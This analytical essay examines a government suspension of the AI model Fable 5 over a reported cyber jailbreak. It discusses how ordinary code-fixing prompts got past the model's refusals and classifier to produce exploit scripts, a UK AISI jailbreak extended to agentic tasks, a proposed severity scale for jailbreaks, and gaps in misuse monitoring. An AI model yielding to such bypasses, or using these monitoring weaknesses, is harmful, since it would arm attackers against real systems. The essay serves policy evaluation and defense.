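Anthropic said the letter didn't specify the national security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner." According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the US could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that adversaries would gain anything from a jailbreak.

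The government may have had more evidence than the one potential jailbreak that Anthropic understood officials had received. CyberScoop mentions a report from another researcher in addition to Amazon's, and CNAS refers to researchers at several other companies. CNAS also says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic had failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access to the model, which makes the order look less abrupt than in Anthropic's account.

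More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report. Their letter is therefore poor evidence about what the researchers had found, though it is good evidence that defenders valued the model.

A more worrying result was already public. CNAS points out that Fable 5's model card described a jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute developed in hours for single exchanges and extended in days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic didn't consider it universal, but an attacker would probably prefer a jailbreak that works throughout a long task to one that needs several manual steps to produce a test script.

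### A repair outside the main model

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new safety classifier that targets the behavior in the report. The classifier was ready in under three weeks, and Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company didn't report any change to Fable 5's training, although the technique had got past both the model's trained refusals and the old classifier.

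The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report. It isn't an estimate of how often the classifier would stop someone who described the same work in another innocent way.

Moussouris had predicted that any repair would make the model less useful for defense. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish how many more. On July 2, Moussouris complained that the US was still slowing down defenders even though Fable 5 was back.

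When the new classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. But Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, a user who triggers the classifier might get much the same answer. The classifier can still be worthwhile if it stops Fable 5 from working on harder problems that Opus 4.8 can't solve, but it probably did little to address the findings that prompted the order.

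Anthropic also says researchers from CAISI, the government's AI testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong." This is Anthropic's paraphrase, and it doesn't include a success rate or the number of hours the researchers spent. Fable 5 withstood the outside test reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but that test took place in July, after the repair, so it doesn't show how strong the original safeguards were.

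Several of the most important claims therefore depend on Anthropic's word:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The government's letter gave no specific reason | Anthropic alone |
| What the Amazon report contained | Anthropic, and Moussouris, who read the copy Anthropic gave her |
| Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit | Anthropic's tests alone, though Moussouris says the same prompts would work on any capable model |
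| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic alone |
| CAISI considers the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic's paraphrase alone |
| The repaired safeguards withstood a test in July | FAR.AI, an outside research group |

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Security teams use a shared standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no equivalent in June, so Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to compare their judgments. Anthropic then proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modeled on CVSS.

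The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get the level. If the jailbreak gives attackers no new capability, the assessor assigns CJS-0 and stops. Otherwise the assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

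The next table applies the criteria to the Amazon report and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak, a single prompt posted online that gets Fable 5 to find unknown vulnerabilities and build working exploits for many kinds of systems. The ratings are estimates and do not come from Anthropic.

| Criterion | Amazon report | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, if Anthropic's tests are right | Very high, because it speeds up even experts |
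| Breadth: how many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Fairly low, because it worked on several vulnerabilities but only one kind of task | Very high |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort an attack takes once someone knows the technique | Moderate, because the prompts are simple but the scripts took several manual steps | Very high, because it works on the first try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Very high, because the wording is ordinary and was soon in the news | Very high |
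| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The Amazon technique gets CJS-0 even though it is easy to find. This seems right, because a well-known way to get what everyone already has doesn't help an attacker. But the result then depends entirely on the first criterion, and only Anthropic's tests support giving the Amazon report a zero on it. If the technique also revealed vulnerabilities in harder code that no other model could find, the same simple prompts would make it a serious jailbreak.

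The universal jailbreak would score lower if it took weeks of skilled prompting and only a trusted tester knew about it. The developer would have time to fix it, but the score could rise quickly if the tester's notes leaked.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate how a jailbreak's severity score can change over time. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it before anyone else would have been serious, but today that jailbreak would score zero because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. By the same rule, jailbreaks of one developer's model can become less severe because a competitor releases a capable model with weaker safeguards. The lower score may accurately describe what an attacker gains, but it doesn't mean the developer's safeguards have improved.

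The draft also leaves room for disagreement about when to raise a score. It permits a higher score when the jailbreak depends on a fundamental ability and will take a long time to repair. Moussouris used a similar fact, that the technique depends on the ability to fix code, to argue for leaving it alone. The draft needs to distinguish abilities that are hard to block because they are dangerous and deeply learned from those that are hard to block because ordinary programmers use them all day.

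CNAS proposes a different scale that shares some of these criteria and adds *depth*, which is whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a longer conversation or an extended task with tools. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak would rate higher on depth than Amazon's. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other developers' models and judge its severity. In June, an outside test on weaker models could have confirmed or refuted Anthropic's main defense.

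By November the idea had spread beyond Anthropic's partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style scale that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which overlap with Anthropic's criteria (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The scale was still only proposed, so an assessor who sees a severity rating should check which scale it uses and who assigned it.

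In August, the White House announced its own framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how the framework would apply to another report like Amazon's.

Anthropic also opened a program on HackerOne where researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Unlike Anthropic's earlier bounties, it doesn't pay them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls the program open and friendly to disclosure, but contrasts it with Anthropic's "locked-down program" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure after the suspension, not to the severity of the risks. The number of reports Anthropic confirmed and the time each repair took would be useful measures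 of the program.

### What each side has to show

A government that treats every bypass as a breached boundary will find a reason to withdraw every model. Anthropic warned in June that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the UK AI Security Institute's findings support the warning, since it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested up to December 2025. Anthropic said at the time that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but under this standard even a narrow one is enough to withdraw a model.

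Officials had good reason to investigate quickly rather than wait for an attack. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 was the same model behind stronger safeguards. But before cutting off hundreds of millions of people, officials should have been able to explain what the bypass let an attacker do that was impossible the week before, and why no milder response would work. CNAS lists milder responses that include repairing the specific jailbreak and checking users' identities, and the government eventually accepted versions of both.

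A developer that calls its safeguards defense in depth can't be blamed merely because one layer failed, but it should show that the other layers limited the damage. Anthropic's strategy for Fable 5 relied partly on monitoring, but its evidence about the Amazon report mostly concerned how narrow the jailbreak was and how little an attacker would gain from it. In its two June posts about the suspension, Anthropic didn't report whether its monitoring had detected the Amazon researchers or whether anyone else had used the technique.

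Monitoring might not have helped much, because programmers constantly ask models to fix code, and someone reading the logs would have trouble telling an attacker from an ordinary customer. If so, Anthropic should have said that its case depended on the lack of capability gain, because the other layers couldn't be expected to catch this technique.

Anthropic later published better evidence about its monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges whether a conversation is harmful after each of its replies and assigns it a priority for human review. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account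 for harmful conversations that it missed.

Since June, the method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. That misuse may not have involved jailbreaks, but it shows that the other monitoring had serious gaps. If a developer says that monitoring will catch whatever gets past a model's refusals, an assessor should therefore ask the developer to stage attacks and report how many the monitoring caught and how quickly.
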